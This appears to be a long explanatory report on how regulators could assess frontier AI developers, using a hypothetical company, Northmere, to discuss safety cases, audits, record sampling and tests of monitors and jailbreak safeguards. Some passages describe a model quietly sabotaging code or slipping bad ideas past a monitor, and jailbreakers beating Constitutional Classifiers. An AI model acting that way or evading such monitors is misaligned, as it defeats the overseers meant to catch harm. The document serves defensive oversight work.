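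The result also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If it could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10% a year, the expected damage ranges from $10 million to $10 billion. Northmere could pass or fail depending on which estimate it chose, and a developer will tend to choose a low one.

The bill's definition of benefits also has gaps. A developer could apparently count its own profits as benefits, although other people would bear much of the risk. It could also count everything the model does, even if a safer rival offers nearly all of it. For a fairer comparison, a regulator would count only the benefits Northmere-4 offers beyond those of models already on sale.

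Regulators still have a good reason to consider benefits. A regulator that ignored them would treat a model that helps discover medicines like one that writes advertising, and might refuse both because of the same small risk.

Feakins and colleagues raise another problem with multiplying probability by severity. If there is even a negligible chance of a model ending humanity, the severity seems infinite, and no benefit could outweigh it. They suggest a principle from British safety law that requires a company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The company may stop when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

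Suppose a second monitor would cost Northmere $5 million a year and cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. It would reduce the expected damage by $1 billion, so Northmere would have to install it under ALARP. Under the benefit test, Northmere could leave the monitor out because the model already passes.

Under ALARP, Northmere would also have to list the measures it considered and rejected, with the cost of each and the reason for rejecting it. An assessor can check such a list more easily than a guess at the probability of disaster. A regulator would still need to set an upper limit on risk, because a risk can be as low as a company can practicably make it and still be too high.

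Representative Trahan proposed revisions to the bill on 19 November that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She had not yet released the full text. If the bill moved forward, officials would need a workable definition of "inadequate" before they could use this power.

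### Who loses when the evidence is thin

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence has to be.

Suppose every harmful command in Northmere's trial was an attempt to send files to an outside server, and nobody tested whether the monitor would detect the model quietly sabotaging code. Under approval regulation, Northmere has the burden of proof, so it has to run more tests or ask for approval for a narrower range of activities.

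Now suppose the government has to act instead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence supports the order". A gap in Northmere's testing is not evidence of imminent catastrophe, so the same test results would probably lead to the opposite outcome, and the company would carry on.

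Putting the burden of proof on the government also discourages testing. The developer holds most of the evidence, and if it never runs a test, officials can't use a bad result against it.

The Secretary's burden would be lighter in court than at the hearing. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and so would not decide afresh whether the model was dangerous. Officials would still need to know enough to issue the order in the first place.

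The main objection to putting the burden of proof on applicants is that it could amount to a ban. Nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt that a new model will never contribute to a catastrophe, so a regulator that demanded such proof would refuse everyone. The regulator can avoid this by setting a separate standard for each part of the claim. It can demand strong evidence that the monitor catches 95% of planted commands, because Northmere can produce that evidence. For the overall risk, it can ask for a reasoned argument that holds up under determined attempts to find fault with it.

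A narrower claim also needs less evidence. Permission for 120 engineers to use a system on one network should be easier to justify than permission to sell it to thousands of strangers. But the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test, so assessors shouldn't treat internal use as harmless.

A deadline can shift the burden back to the government. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

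The deadline protects companies from an agency that never answers. But a shortage of staff at the NSA would favour the applicant, and a developer could gain by answering the agency's questions slowly. Pausing the deadline while the agency waits for answers would remove the incentive to delay.

### Building the safety case

Once Northmere knows what it has to prove, it can present the proof as a safety case. Feakins and colleagues trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. It later spread to offshore energy, healthcare, cars and high-rise buildings. Under a British defence ministry definition that they quote, the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". AI developers have become more interested in safety cases since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks, and OpenAI has called for them before training runs.

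Northmere's case begins with its top claim, the one about January to June 2027. That claim is too broad to test directly, so Northmere divides it into sub-claims, at least one for each group of control measures. Each sub-claim depends on an assumption, which the company writes next to it.

| Group | Sub-claim for internal use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Only the 120 named engineers send requests to the model | Nobody shares a login |
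| Monitoring | The monitor flags at least 95% of planted harmful commands before they run | The planted commands resemble those the model would really issue |
| Containment | No data leaves or enters the isolated network during the riskiest tests | Northmere knows about every connection, including maintenance laptops |
| Security of weights | Hired specialists with an ordinary engineer's access fail to copy the weights in 30 days | Real thieves have no more skill or time than the specialists |
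| Stop or roll back | Staff stop every running copy within five minutes in each of six unannounced drills | Staff know where every copy is running |

When Northmere applies to sell access, some sub-claims have to change. A list of 120 engineers doesn't cover customers, so the company might instead claim that if testers apply 200 times under false identities, no more than two will get access to the strongest computer-security functions.

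The next step is the argument for why the sub-claims, if true, support the top claim. Northmere argues that a catastrophe would require someone to misuse the model, the model to act harmfully by itself, or a thief to take the weights, and that at least one measure guards against each. An assessor should look for routes to catastrophe that Northmere has left out. For example, the model could suggest a bad idea that an engineer trusts and carries out, so it never appears as a suspicious command.

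The assessor should also check whether two measures could fail together. Suppose that in the riskiest tests the monitor misses 4% of harmful commands and the barrier around the network lets 1% through. If the failures are independent, 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 of the commands, or 1 in 2,500, get past both. But if the monitor misses every command that gets through the barrier, the figure is 1 in 100, which is 25 times as high. Before multiplying its results, Northmere has to show that the same trick or stolen password wouldn't defeat both measures.

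The evidence sits below the argument. For monitoring, it is the record of the trial with planted commands. The monitor scored 96%, just above the 95% in the sub-claim, and Northmere will have to allow for sampling error.

Evidence needs an argument connecting it to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for supporting the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack with evidence but no reasoning to connect the two. If Northmere did the same, it would not explain why success with planted commands predicts success with real ones. Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the reasoning and evidence beneath it and makes missing steps easier to see.

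Finally, Northmere records its reasons for doubt. An entry about the monitor might read: "Our own staff wrote all 500 commands in two weeks, and the model may produce subtler ones. Outside testers will write 200 more by 15 March. The head of security is responsible." Safety engineers keep similar lists of dangers, called hazard logs, and assign someone to deal with each.

Some doubts will remain. The assumption about thieves is probably false if a foreign state wants the weights, because a state could spend years trying to steal them. Northmere can improve its security or accept the remaining risk. In either case, a named person with the authority to stop the project should sign the decision. The regulator then has to decide whether the public should accept that risk too.

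### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Feakins and colleagues report a related worry from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that safety engineers already use safety cases to gather evidence about risk throughout development. This answers Greenblatt better than it answers Leveson, because a team can gather evidence for years and still collect mostly evidence that its system is safe.

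A better reply to Leveson is to have someone else argue against approval. Northmere could pay a second team to write the best case for refusal and send it to the assessor with the safety case. Clymer and colleagues have suggested reviewing such "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Those objections don't settle whether a regulator should ask for both. The second team would also need protection, because its members work for a company that wants approval.

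In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft but had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

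Northmere would make the same mistake if it reasoned that Northmere-4 must be safe because Northmere-3 never caused an incident. Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod team used the method badly, and Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. That is fair but only partly reassuring, because complacent people most need a method that works. An assessor can at least ask Northmere what it changed because of writing the case. If the company found no new hazards, fixed nothing and resolved no doubts, the document was probably written for show.

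### Safety from the start of development

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases could become paperwork too, because developers tend to write them late. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. They think too much of the work on AI safety cases treats a model as safe because its developer tested it before release and found nothing wrong. They also reject the suggestion, which they attribute to Hilton and colleagues, that arguments about a company's organisation and training matter only for less capable systems. They reply that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety may depend on a well-run company.

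AI researchers recommend safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them. If this criticism is right and the AI versions leave out most of what those industries do, experience with nuclear plants and aircraft is no longer evidence for the AI versions.

One reply is that AI is only partly comparable to aircraft, because an aircraft designer knows what each part is for, while the developer of a neural network can't trace most of its behaviour to any decision. Careful development is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI, so more of the evidence has to come from testing. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI. Their example of a better safety case is only illustrative and takes its evidence from published research, so it doesn't show that the approach works for a real model.

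Their advice is still useful to Northmere because early decisions are part of the evidence. Northmere should be able to show why it left certain data out of training, who could have stopped the training run, and what it did when an early version misbehaved. If it waits until it applies for approval to collect those records, many will no longer exist. Northmere should begin the safety case for Northmere-5 before training and keep updating it until retiring the model.

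## Documents and records, and how to check that they are true

An approval file contains plans, which Northmere writes before it acts, and records, which its staff make while they work. The records count as operating evidence only if they are complete and nobody has altered them, so the assessor has to compare the file with sources that Northmere didn't write to get approval.

### What belongs in the file

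| Item | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Northmere has set rules for itself | Whether anyone follows them |
| Risk assessments | It looked for dangers before acting | Which dangers it missed |
| Model report or system card (a summary of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) | What it knew about this version at release | Whether it left out bad results |
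| Named officers with power to stop work | Someone can refuse | Whether anyone ever has |
| Access lists | Who may reach the weights and test machines | Whether others got in another way |
| Change records | Which version ran, with which tools, on which day | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Minutes of release decisions, with dissent | Who decided, on what evidence, and who objected | What people said outside the meeting |
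| Logs of alerts and responses | The monitor ran and people reacted | What the monitor missed |
| Drill reports | Staff can stop the model in the time claimed | Whether they would do so in a real emergency |
| Incident and near-miss registers | Staff notice failures and repair them | Failures that nobody reported |
| Contracts with test partners | How much time, access and freedom outside testers had | How skilled they were |

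The framework is the easiest item to obtain and the weakest evidence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published frameworks of twelve developers. All twelve cover accountability and how the company will update the document. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. An assessor can therefore tell that a framework without a halting rule lacks something most of the twelve include, but the comparison doesn't show whether any of the companies would halt.

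A job title is not enough to prove that the officer can stop work, so Northmere should also include the written authority and an example of its use. If the head of security can halt a training run only after the chief executive agrees, the chief executive holds that power, and the file should name him or her.

Minutes are useful mainly for the objections in them. If two years of minutes record no disagreement about any release, either every decision was easy or the secretary leaves objections out. People who run complicated software all day make small mistakes, so an empty near-miss register from 120 engineers over six months is more worrying than one with forty small entries.

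Contracts show what the words "independently tested" are worth. They mean little if the testers had five days and Northmere could edit their report.

### OpenAI's framework as a worked example

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a good document for an assessor to practise checking promise by promise, because it is short and the company wrote it with regulators in mind. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

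| What OpenAI promises or states | Can an outsider verify it? | What an assessor should request |
|---|---|---|
| It publishes a log of material changes to the framework within 30 days | Largely, by comparing saved copies with the log | The date each change took effect |
| It publishes details of its risk assessments when a model launches | That they exist, yes; that they are complete, no | The raw test results |
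| Its security has SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification | Partly, if it shares the report or certificate | Which systems the auditors covered |
| It writes a justification for accepting each model's risks | No | The justification and proof of its date |
| More than one person must approve access to unreleased weights | No | Approvals and access logs |
| The granting of access to model parameters "may be monitored and logged" | No | A firm commitment, then the logs |
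| It runs models in a sandbox, with restricted outgoing connections "by default" | No | Every exception and who approved it |
| It assesses the framework at least once a year | No | The assessment and any repairs that followed |
| It may consult outside experts | Only if it or the experts publish something | Contracts and original reports |

OpenAI states that it limits and monitors access to the parameters, but says only that it "may" log grants of that access. A company that logged no grants would still be keeping a promise that it "may" log them, and an assessor checking whether the right people got access would have no logged grants to sample.

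The phrase "by default" causes a similar problem. The sentence about the sandbox could be true even if several tests ran with wider connections. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside an internal test, about two months after publishing the framework. The breach doesn't prove the sentence false, which is a reason to ask for a claim that such a breach could contradict.

The framework makes two companies responsible for legal compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. It refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework for more on who governs releases. An approval file would need to name a person who can stop a release and a deputy for when that person is away.

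An applicant that submitted only a document like OpenAI's framework would describe its control measures without proving that it carries them out. This does not mean that OpenAI broke a rule, since it wrote the framework to comply with laws that mostly require disclosure. An assessor could also read the missing details confidentially.

### Controls on one date and controls over a period

The term "SOC 2 Type II", which OpenAI uses, comes from accounting, where auditors have long had to distinguish between having a control and using it. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines how a service provider protects systems and data. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report includes management's statement about its controls, the accountant's opinion of that statement, and, where the accountant tested how well the controls operated, the tests and their results.

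A Type 1 SOC report describes a company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, usually 6 to 12 months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). A Type 1 report doesn't assess whether the controls operated effectively, according to *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* by the accounting firm Wolf & Company. The firm accepts that a company may have a good reason for choosing a Type 1 report, such as a recent merger that changed its controls, but advises readers to ask what the reason was.

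Suppose an auditor visits Northmere on 1 January 2027 and finds the monitor installed, connected and correctly set up. A Type 1 report would record this accurately. In March, engineers switch the monitor off for one research group, then switch it back on in April. An auditor making a second Type 1 visit on 30 June would again find everything in order. An auditor preparing a Type 2 report for January to June would test records from throughout the period and would have a fair chance of finding the gap.

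This is why approval to sell access should depend on the second kind of evidence. Customers will use the model every day, so the regulator needs to know how the company behaves when no auditor is there.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report still wouldn't be enough, because its criteria cover only security, availability, the accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy. An auditor could give Northmere a clean report on all of them without considering whether the monitor can recognise sabotage in software. The regulator would have to use the same audit method but supply its own criteria.

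Nor would it solve the problem of Northmere's first application, when the company has no operating record for Northmere-4.

### "Adequate arrangements" in nuclear licensing

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, has a partial answer to this problem. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) describes a period of "shadow working", in which an applicant follows its management arrangements as if it already held a licence. The period should be long enough for the applicant to find faults, fix them and test again. ONR reviews the results before deciding whether to grant a licence.

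Northmere could do the same with Northmere-3. For three months its staff would run the new monitor, approve access in pairs, hold unannounced drills and keep minutes under the rules they propose for Northmere-4. The results would show whether the staff follow the procedures when they are busy, but not that the monitor can catch a more capable model. ONR usually wants the most shadow working from new organisations and may want none from an operator whose record it already knows.

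Most of the 36 conditions attached to a British nuclear licence leave the details to the operator. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) repeatedly requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for matters such as training, emergencies or changes to the plant. This wording covers the three things an AI assessor has to establish, which are that the developer has arrangements, that it carries them out, and that they are good enough.

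Several conditions would suit Northmere with little change:

- A safety committee has at least seven members, including someone independent of the operation. The operator sends ONR a full record within 14 days of each meeting.
- If the operator intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.
- A suitably qualified person signs and dates a report of every inspection and test of equipment that affects safety.
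- The operator keeps the records that the licence requires for 30 years, unless ONR approves another period.
- ONR can declare a person unfit to supervise safety work, and the operator must then remove that person from the role.

The condition about rejected advice is the most useful of these. An assessor who reads minutes a year later may never learn that management overruled its own experts, but a duty to report it at the time creates a record outside the company. OpenAI's framework refers to recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group but does not commit the company to telling a regulator when leaders reject them.

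According to ONR's *General inspection guide*, its inspectors work by sampling and judge what they find against the law and "relevant good practice". They announce most visits so that staff and records will be available, but they can arrive unannounced, and they hide those visits from the operator in the planning system. The guide tells them not to share their questions beforehand and suggests setting aside half a day to walk around a site, watch a shift handover and talk to workers.

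ONR's *LC 6* (2025), a guide to the sixth licence condition, has inspectors examine the arrangements for keeping records separately from how staff implement them. Inspectors check who can open and alter records, whether back-ups work, and whether staff keep important data in uncontrolled spreadsheets. These checks apply directly to an AI company, where an administrator might be able to edit a log without leaving a trace.

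The main weakness of the comparison is that "adequate" is harder to judge for AI. A nuclear inspector can compare one reactor's maintenance schedule with decades of practice at others. Nobody has a comparable record of good practice for monitoring AI agents, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same monitor is adequate. A regulator that copied ONR's method today could reliably judge whether Northmere carries out its arrangements, but would be less reliable in judging whether they are good enough.

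ONR's experience also suggests that too much paperwork is a risk. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR announced simpler guidance and said it wanted operators to use their safety cases in daily work, rather than write documents "produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". Most of Northmere's file should therefore consist of records its staff need anyway. If only assessors read the drill reports, staff are probably learning little from the drills.

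### Following one decision from the rule to the record

An assessor can learn a lot by choosing a single decision and following it through the company. Suppose Northmere's framework contains this rule:

> Nobody may connect the model to a new tool until the monitor has flagged at least 95% of planted commands that use the tool and until the head of security has signed.

In April 2027, Northmere connected the model to a tool that installs outside software. The assessor chooses this decision from the change records without telling Northmere in advance, and then takes these steps:

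1. Find the version of the framework that was in force in April and confirm the wording of the rule.
2. Read the signed test report, then recount the score from the raw results.
3. Read the minutes of the meeting that approved the connection and note who objected.
4. Compare the date of the signature with the servers' own record of when the model first used the tool.

The test report is dated 8 April and gives a score of 97%. The head of security signed on 10 April. But server records show that the model first used the tool on 7 April, so a team had connected it before the test was finished. Every document in the file was accurate, and only comparing them with the server records revealed the violation.

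The assessor then interviews people separately. They might include the engineer who connected the tool, the person who handles alerts at night, the head of security and anyone who objected. ONR recommends mixing open and closed questions, giving "Tell me, Explain, Describe" as examples, and warns its inspectors against leading people towards an answer. "Tell me about the last time the monitor held a command" is a better question than "Do you review every held command?", because an employee who has never handled an alert will struggle to answer the first.

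Small differences between accounts are normal, since people forget dates. It is more suspicious if four people use the same unusual phrase, which suggests someone prepared them. It is also suspicious if a manager describes a procedure in detail but the night staff have never heard of it.

Northmere should have a short time to respond to the assessor's findings. ONR treats an inspection as a snapshot and expects an operator to send any contrary evidence promptly, ideally by the next day. A missing approval that turns up within an hour was probably misfiled, but if it takes three weeks to appear, the assessor should check whether it was written after the inspection.

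### How many records to sample

Tracing a decision takes days, so an assessor can do it only a few times. To learn about thousands of routine records, the assessor needs a random sample. The developer must not choose the sample, because it will pick good records.

Suppose a share *p* of the records is faulty. The chance that one record drawn at random is clean is 1 − *p*. If the assessor draws *n* records from a large collection, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

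Now suppose the assessor wants evidence that fewer than 5% are faulty. The sample has to be large enough that it would rarely come out clean if the true rate were 5% or more. At the usual 95% confidence level, "rarely" means no more than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The assessor therefore needs 59 clean records. For a fault rate below 1%, the same calculation with 0.99 in place of 0.95 gives 298.1, so the assessor needs 299. In general, *n* clean records support a claim that the fault rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

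By the time Northmere applies to sell access, it has recorded 2,400 grants of temporary access to the weights and the test machines. Before sampling these grants, the assessor defines a fault as a grant with no second approver, no work-related reason, or access that stayed open after its end date. If 59 randomly chosen grants are clean, the assessor can conclude that fewer than 5% are faulty. But 5% of 2,400 is 120 grants, which would leave many ways to reach the weights. If 299 randomly chosen grants are clean, the limit falls to 1%, or 24 grants.

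Even 24 improper grants may be too many, because a thief needs only one. If exactly one of the 2,400 was improper, a sample of 299 has about a 1 in 8 chance of including it. Sampling is a good way to measure how carefully a company follows a routine, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous exception.

The assessor can partly address this by having a program check all 2,400 grants for missing approvers and late end dates, which takes minutes. People can then spend their time on a sample of the reasons, which a program is less able to judge. If only 40 of the grants were for emergency access, a random sample of 59 would include about one of them, so it makes more sense to read all 40.

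If the sample contains a fault, Northmere can't simply ask for another 59 records. If 5% of its grants were faulty, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing any one attempt, but about an even chance of passing at least once in 14. The assessor should decide before sampling what happens if a fault is found. One reasonable plan is to check 93 records and allow one fault, which supports the same claim that the fault rate is below 5%.

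The calculation also assumes that the assessor recognises every faulty record. If the assessor recognises only four in five, 59 clean-looking records support a limit of about 6% rather than 5%. If Northmere's staff have forged the missing approvals well, the assessor may recognise none, in which case checking more records would not help.

The choice of list to sample from also matters, because an assessor who samples the access log can find recorded grants that were improper, but not grants that nobody recorded. Auditors deal with this by sampling from a different list. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of sampling departed employees and confirming that the company revoked their access. Northmere's assessor could ask the payroll department for the names of people who have left, then look for each name in the list of working accounts.

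### Cloud providers, customers and whistleblowers

Northmere runs its own payroll, and the best comparisons use records that the company doesn't control. If Northmere rents its computers, the cloud provider's bills are one such record. Suppose the company's list of running models accounts for 40,000 chip-hours in March and the provider charged for 46,000. The difference could be failed jobs, idle machines or a training run that never appeared in the file. A developer that owns its data centres can't offer this check, and its electricity bills are a much cruder substitute.

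Customers can say whether Northmere verified their identity before giving them its earlier model's strongest computer-security functions, and whether it warned them about an incident. Test partners can supply their original report. If it contains eight findings and Northmere's model report includes five, the assessor should ask about the other three.

Whistleblowers can tell the assessor where to look, which sampling cannot do. An engineer who knows that the monitor was off for one group in March can save the assessor weeks of searching. ONR tells its inspectors that people may raise concerns with them directly, and that they must find out whether each concern is a complaint or a protected disclosure, because the two follow different processes.

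When an engineer discloses a problem, the assessor should treat the disclosure as a lead and look for records that confirm or contradict it, because the engineer may be mistaken, may have seen only part of what happened, or may have a grudge. To protect the engineer, the assessor can request every research group's records for the month in question, so that nobody can tell which group prompted the request.

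An absence of whistleblowers proves little, especially at a company where employees own shares that could lose value if the regulator refuses approval. Northmere's file should include its standard employment and severance contracts, and the assessor should check that they don't stop anyone from talking to the regulator. The assessor should also give every employee a way to get in touch without going through a manager.

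### How a file can mislead

Backdating makes a late decision look like an early one. If Northmere's risk assessment for the software-installing tool is dated 5 April but includes the 97% score from the test on 8 April, somebody must have written or changed it after that date. Most such mistakes are less obvious, so the assessor should also check when the company's systems first stored the file and ask for the email that circulated it.

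An administrator can alter those traces as well. To make such changes detectable, Northmere could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of its logs every night. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and recalculating it gives a different result if anyone has edited the file. The regulator could later check whether anyone had rewritten April's log, though not whether the entries were true when they were made. It would not need to store the log itself. This would suit ONR, whose inspectors prefer to leave documents with the operator, partly because keeping them might look like accepting everything in them.

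Late paperwork isn't always dishonest. People forget forms during a busy week and fill them in afterwards. Northmere should allow this as long as they mark the entry as late, because punishing every late entry will produce more false dates.

Selective logging is harder to spot because every entry is true but some are missing. Northmere could report that staff reviewed 100% of March's alerts within ten minutes, but an unmonitored command never raises an alert. Suppose the servers' own records show 1.2 million commands from the model in March, while the monitor's log contains 1.08 million. A tenth of the commands went unmonitored, and if they all came from one research group, the assessor has found the switched-off monitor without a whistleblower. An assessor should compare these totals before looking at how well the company responds to alerts.

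A company can also mislead an assessor with records that are all complete and correctly dated. Suppose that Northmere's monitor scores 93% in a new trial on 8 June, below the 95% that the company's framework requires. On 10 June management lowers the requirement to 90%, and on 12 June it approves the release. A compliance audit would find that Northmere followed its framework. The assessor therefore needs every version of the framework, with the date it took effect, and should ask which test results management had seen when it made each change.

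OpenAI's changelog would help with this, but perhaps too late. The company promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, so it could change a rule on 1 June, release a model on 5 June and not publish the change until 1 July.

Nuclear operators have less freedom, because once ONR has approved an arrangement, they can't alter it until ONR approves the alteration. ONR decides which parts of an operator's arrangements need its approval. An AI regulator could be just as selective, since developers change their models and software all the time and approving every change would be slow. It might make Northmere get approval before changing the monitor's required score, the list of people who can authorise a release, or the time limit for stopping the model. If Northmere then thought that 95% was too strict, it could argue for 90% before the release, and the regulator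 would know about the 93% result.

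## Test results, and what their numbers prove

A required score of 95% is useful only if the regulator knows what it proves. In Northmere's trial, the monitor flagged 480 of 500 planted commands, or 96%. With a sample that size, the monitor's true rate on such commands could be as low as about 94%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support its claim of at least 95%, Northmere needed the monitor to flag at least 484.

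The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for testing safeguards against misuse. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against which attackers, lists the safeguards, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. Stating the requirement first makes it harder to lower after a bad score. The institute also wants third parties to gather or check the evidence.

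### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the regulator wants to know that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful commands get past the monitor. The calculation that gave 59 clean records now gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,960

so Northmere needs about 29,960 independent trials without a single miss. If the monitor misses one, the number rises to about 47,400. Northmere ran 500 trials and had 20 misses, so it can't come close to supporting this claim.

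A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts is weak protection against someone who can keep trying for an afternoon. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

Both calculations assume independent attempts, which are rare. A tester who needs 30,000 harmful commands will usually write a few hundred and have a program vary the wording. If the monitor misses one version, it will probably miss many of the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each command and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 300 commands in 100 versions each and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 594 independent ones. Even if the monitor caught everything, Northmere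 could claim only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 200.

An attacker's chances also depend on whether attempts succeed independently of one another. Imagine a safeguard that always fails against 1% of attack techniques and never fails against the rest. Someone who picks a technique at random and uses it 100 times has a 1% chance of getting through, compared with 63% if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success. But if the technique works, all 100 attempts succeed. The average number of successes is one in both cases, so an average block rate can't distinguish a safeguard that occasionally fails against any technique from one that always fails against a few.

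### Identity checks and blocked requests

Northmere's claim about customers allows two successes in 200 applications made under false identities. If exactly two succeed, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be about 3%. The result also covers only the tricks that testers may lawfully use. A hired tester can't buy a stolen passport, so someone has to estimate how much easier the task would be for a criminal who can.

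Besides identity checks, which control who uses the model, a second kind of safeguard limits what those people can get from it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are programs that read conversations and block those that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how well four versions resisted people paid to find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past safeguards. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

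Testers tried to get answers to eight harmful questions. A grading system built from AI models compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as well. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
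|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides of a conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. Nobody found an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

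Few safeguards have been tested this seriously, but the production system's lead is based on a single discovery. If it were exactly as weak as the two-stage system, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the previous generation, that figure would be about 12%. Even if the attempts were independent, this is only moderate evidence that the production system beats the previous generation, and very little evidence that it beats the two-stage system. The researchers also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two versions, and the four versions did not all protect the same model.

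A footnote about the two-stage system matters more than the table. The paid testers found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the reward programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A developer could have truthfully told a regulator that 569,000 attempts had produced no such attack, but this would have misled the regulator.

Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic. Outside groups, including the AI Security Institute, also tested various versions, and an assessor would want their original results.

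A block rate also depends on which attacks the developer counts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on that generation, reports a fall from about 16% to 0.5% on a random sample of testers' prompts. Both results may be correct, but the attacks in the first test were far more likely to beat an unguarded model. Without the starting figures, 0.5% looks nearly nine times as good as 4.4%. But the classifiers stopped similar shares of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, about 95% in the first test and 97% in the second.

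A block rate is also meaningless without a false alarm rate, since a model that refuses every request blocks every attack. The production system refused 0.05% of real traffic over a month, or 1 request in 2,000. A developer can usually get a higher block rate by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a precaution. It calls these a "safety margin", which it widened for its Fable 5 model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark that measures how well a model refuses dangerous biology questions without also refusing students and researchers. Northmere should report both rates at the setting it actually uses.

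### Measuring an attacker's time

Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts are hard to connect to real harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much time a safeguard adds to an attacker's work. Experts write a set of requests that represent a route to some large harm. Testers try to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each tester completes per hour spent evading safeguards.

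Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

The developer then estimates what the delay does to the risk. If *p* is an attacker's chance of success after a given time, then

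*p*(with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*)

where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number the attacker makes per day and *E*(*r*) is the total time spent evading safeguards. Take an attacker who needs 60 requests and makes two a day. Without safeguards this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 120. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 120, far fewer will get that far.

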